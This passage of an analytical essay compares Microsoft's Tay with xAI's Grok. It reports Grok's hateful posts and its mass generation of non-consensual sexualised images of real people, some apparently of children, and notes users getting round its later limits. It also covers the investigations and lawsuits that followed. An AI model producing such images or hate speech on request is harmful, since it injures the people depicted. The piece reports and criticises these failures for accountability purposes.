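Julia Stoyanovich, who directs NYU's Center for Responsible AI, disagrees in NYU's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*. She grants that the technology is different but calls the problem similar, because hate speech is bound to appear unless a company deliberately guards against it. The two designs support her view. Both companies let strangers' text influence what their own accounts published, through a command that made Tay repeat a user's words and a second instruction that had Grok copy a user's attitude.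 Neither company had a working check just before publication.

Persily's distinction is also less clear-cut than it looks, because in both cases users exploited something the company had supplied. Tay's "repeat after me" function was part of Microsoft's software. But xAI bears more responsibility than Microsoft, since it had nine more years of examples, including Tay on the same network, and its instructions pushed Grok in the direction it went. Persily is therefore right about whom to blame, though Stoyanovich is right about what designers should learn from the two cases.

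The companies also handled the aftermath differently. Both first pointed to users: Microsoft cited a "coordinated attack" and Musk complained of manipulation. Within four days, xAI named the faulty lines, which Microsoft has not done for Tay in ten years. Grok was soon back, but Microsoft never relaunched Tay. Because xAI had bought X in March 2025, it controlled both the bot and the network, and had less excuse than Microsoft for leaving offensive posts online.

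Grok's public failure also became material for its later answers, a problem that nobody has reported for Tay. After xAI released its next model, Grok 4, users asked the bot for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet, and the results included the joke about MechaHitler, as xAI admitted in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The July posts had been deleted, but what people wrote about them was still online. Bing Chat had similarly found a user's tweet about tricking it.

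### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to alter photographs of real people. They could tag the bot under somebody's photo and ask for the person in a bikini, and the edited picture appeared in the thread below the original. The bot did what the user asked, in public and without the consent of the person pictured, and no hateful text had to leak into the conversation first. This makes the fault closer to Tay's "repeat after me" than the Hitler posts were.

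The first figures came from an outside campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It looked at a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made. From this it estimated that Grok had produced and posted around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that this is 190 images a minute.

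The figure for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. It would be enormous even at half the size. AI Forensics, a research organisation, studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the images in that study contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81 percent of those people presented as women. The two groups counted different things, but both found that such pictures made up a large part of the tool's use.

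At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. xAI then limited the image tool to paying users. NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* quotes Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, calling it an insult that Grok would still make such images "if you're willing to pay for it". On 14 January, more than two weeks into the flood of sexualised images, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

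The restrictions have not been fully effective. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting around the limits were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters also found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people when the user said outright that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

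### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It called the change of 14 January "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. The investigation concerns the company that provides X, because the duties in question apply to services where users share content with each other. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots. Posting in public therefore made Grok's pictures more harmful but gave the regulator a clearer way to act.

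By October, Ofcom had found that some X users who had not proved their age could access pornography, and X had fixed the problem. The regulator then narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible penalties, including a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding.

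On 3 February, police searched X's Paris office in an investigation that covered Grok's Holocaust denial and sexualised deepfakes, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). French prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over in May, and that the prosecutor wanted them to place Musk, his companies and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino under formal investigation.

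In July, xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children (24matins, *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI*, 2026). Later that month Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) describes her case as a test of whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces. xAI and Asato disagree about whether the user or the company is responsible for such pictures.

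Oregon and Virginia sided with Asato's view when they sued on 23 November 2026, by which time xAI and X belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate adversarial testing before release, filters on requests and results, and outside evaluation. It also notes that xAI and X sent the American clearing house 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation in January, up from 116,850 in December. The increase could reflect more exploitation or a more thorough search for it by the companies.

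SpaceX's AI division replied that the people responsible had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that trained filters now screen every request and check every image. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the winter's figures. Effective safeguards would not have let through 190 sexualised images a minute, and many users had needed only a photo and a short request.

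New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit against Musk and his companies. It alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to making such images. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state's announcement does not give dates for the warnings. If the state can prove that they came before the launch, xAI had far more warning about Grok than Microsoft is known to have had about Tay. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

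The European Commission is still investigating too. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports so far mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule as much as it needed to enforce those that already applied to X.
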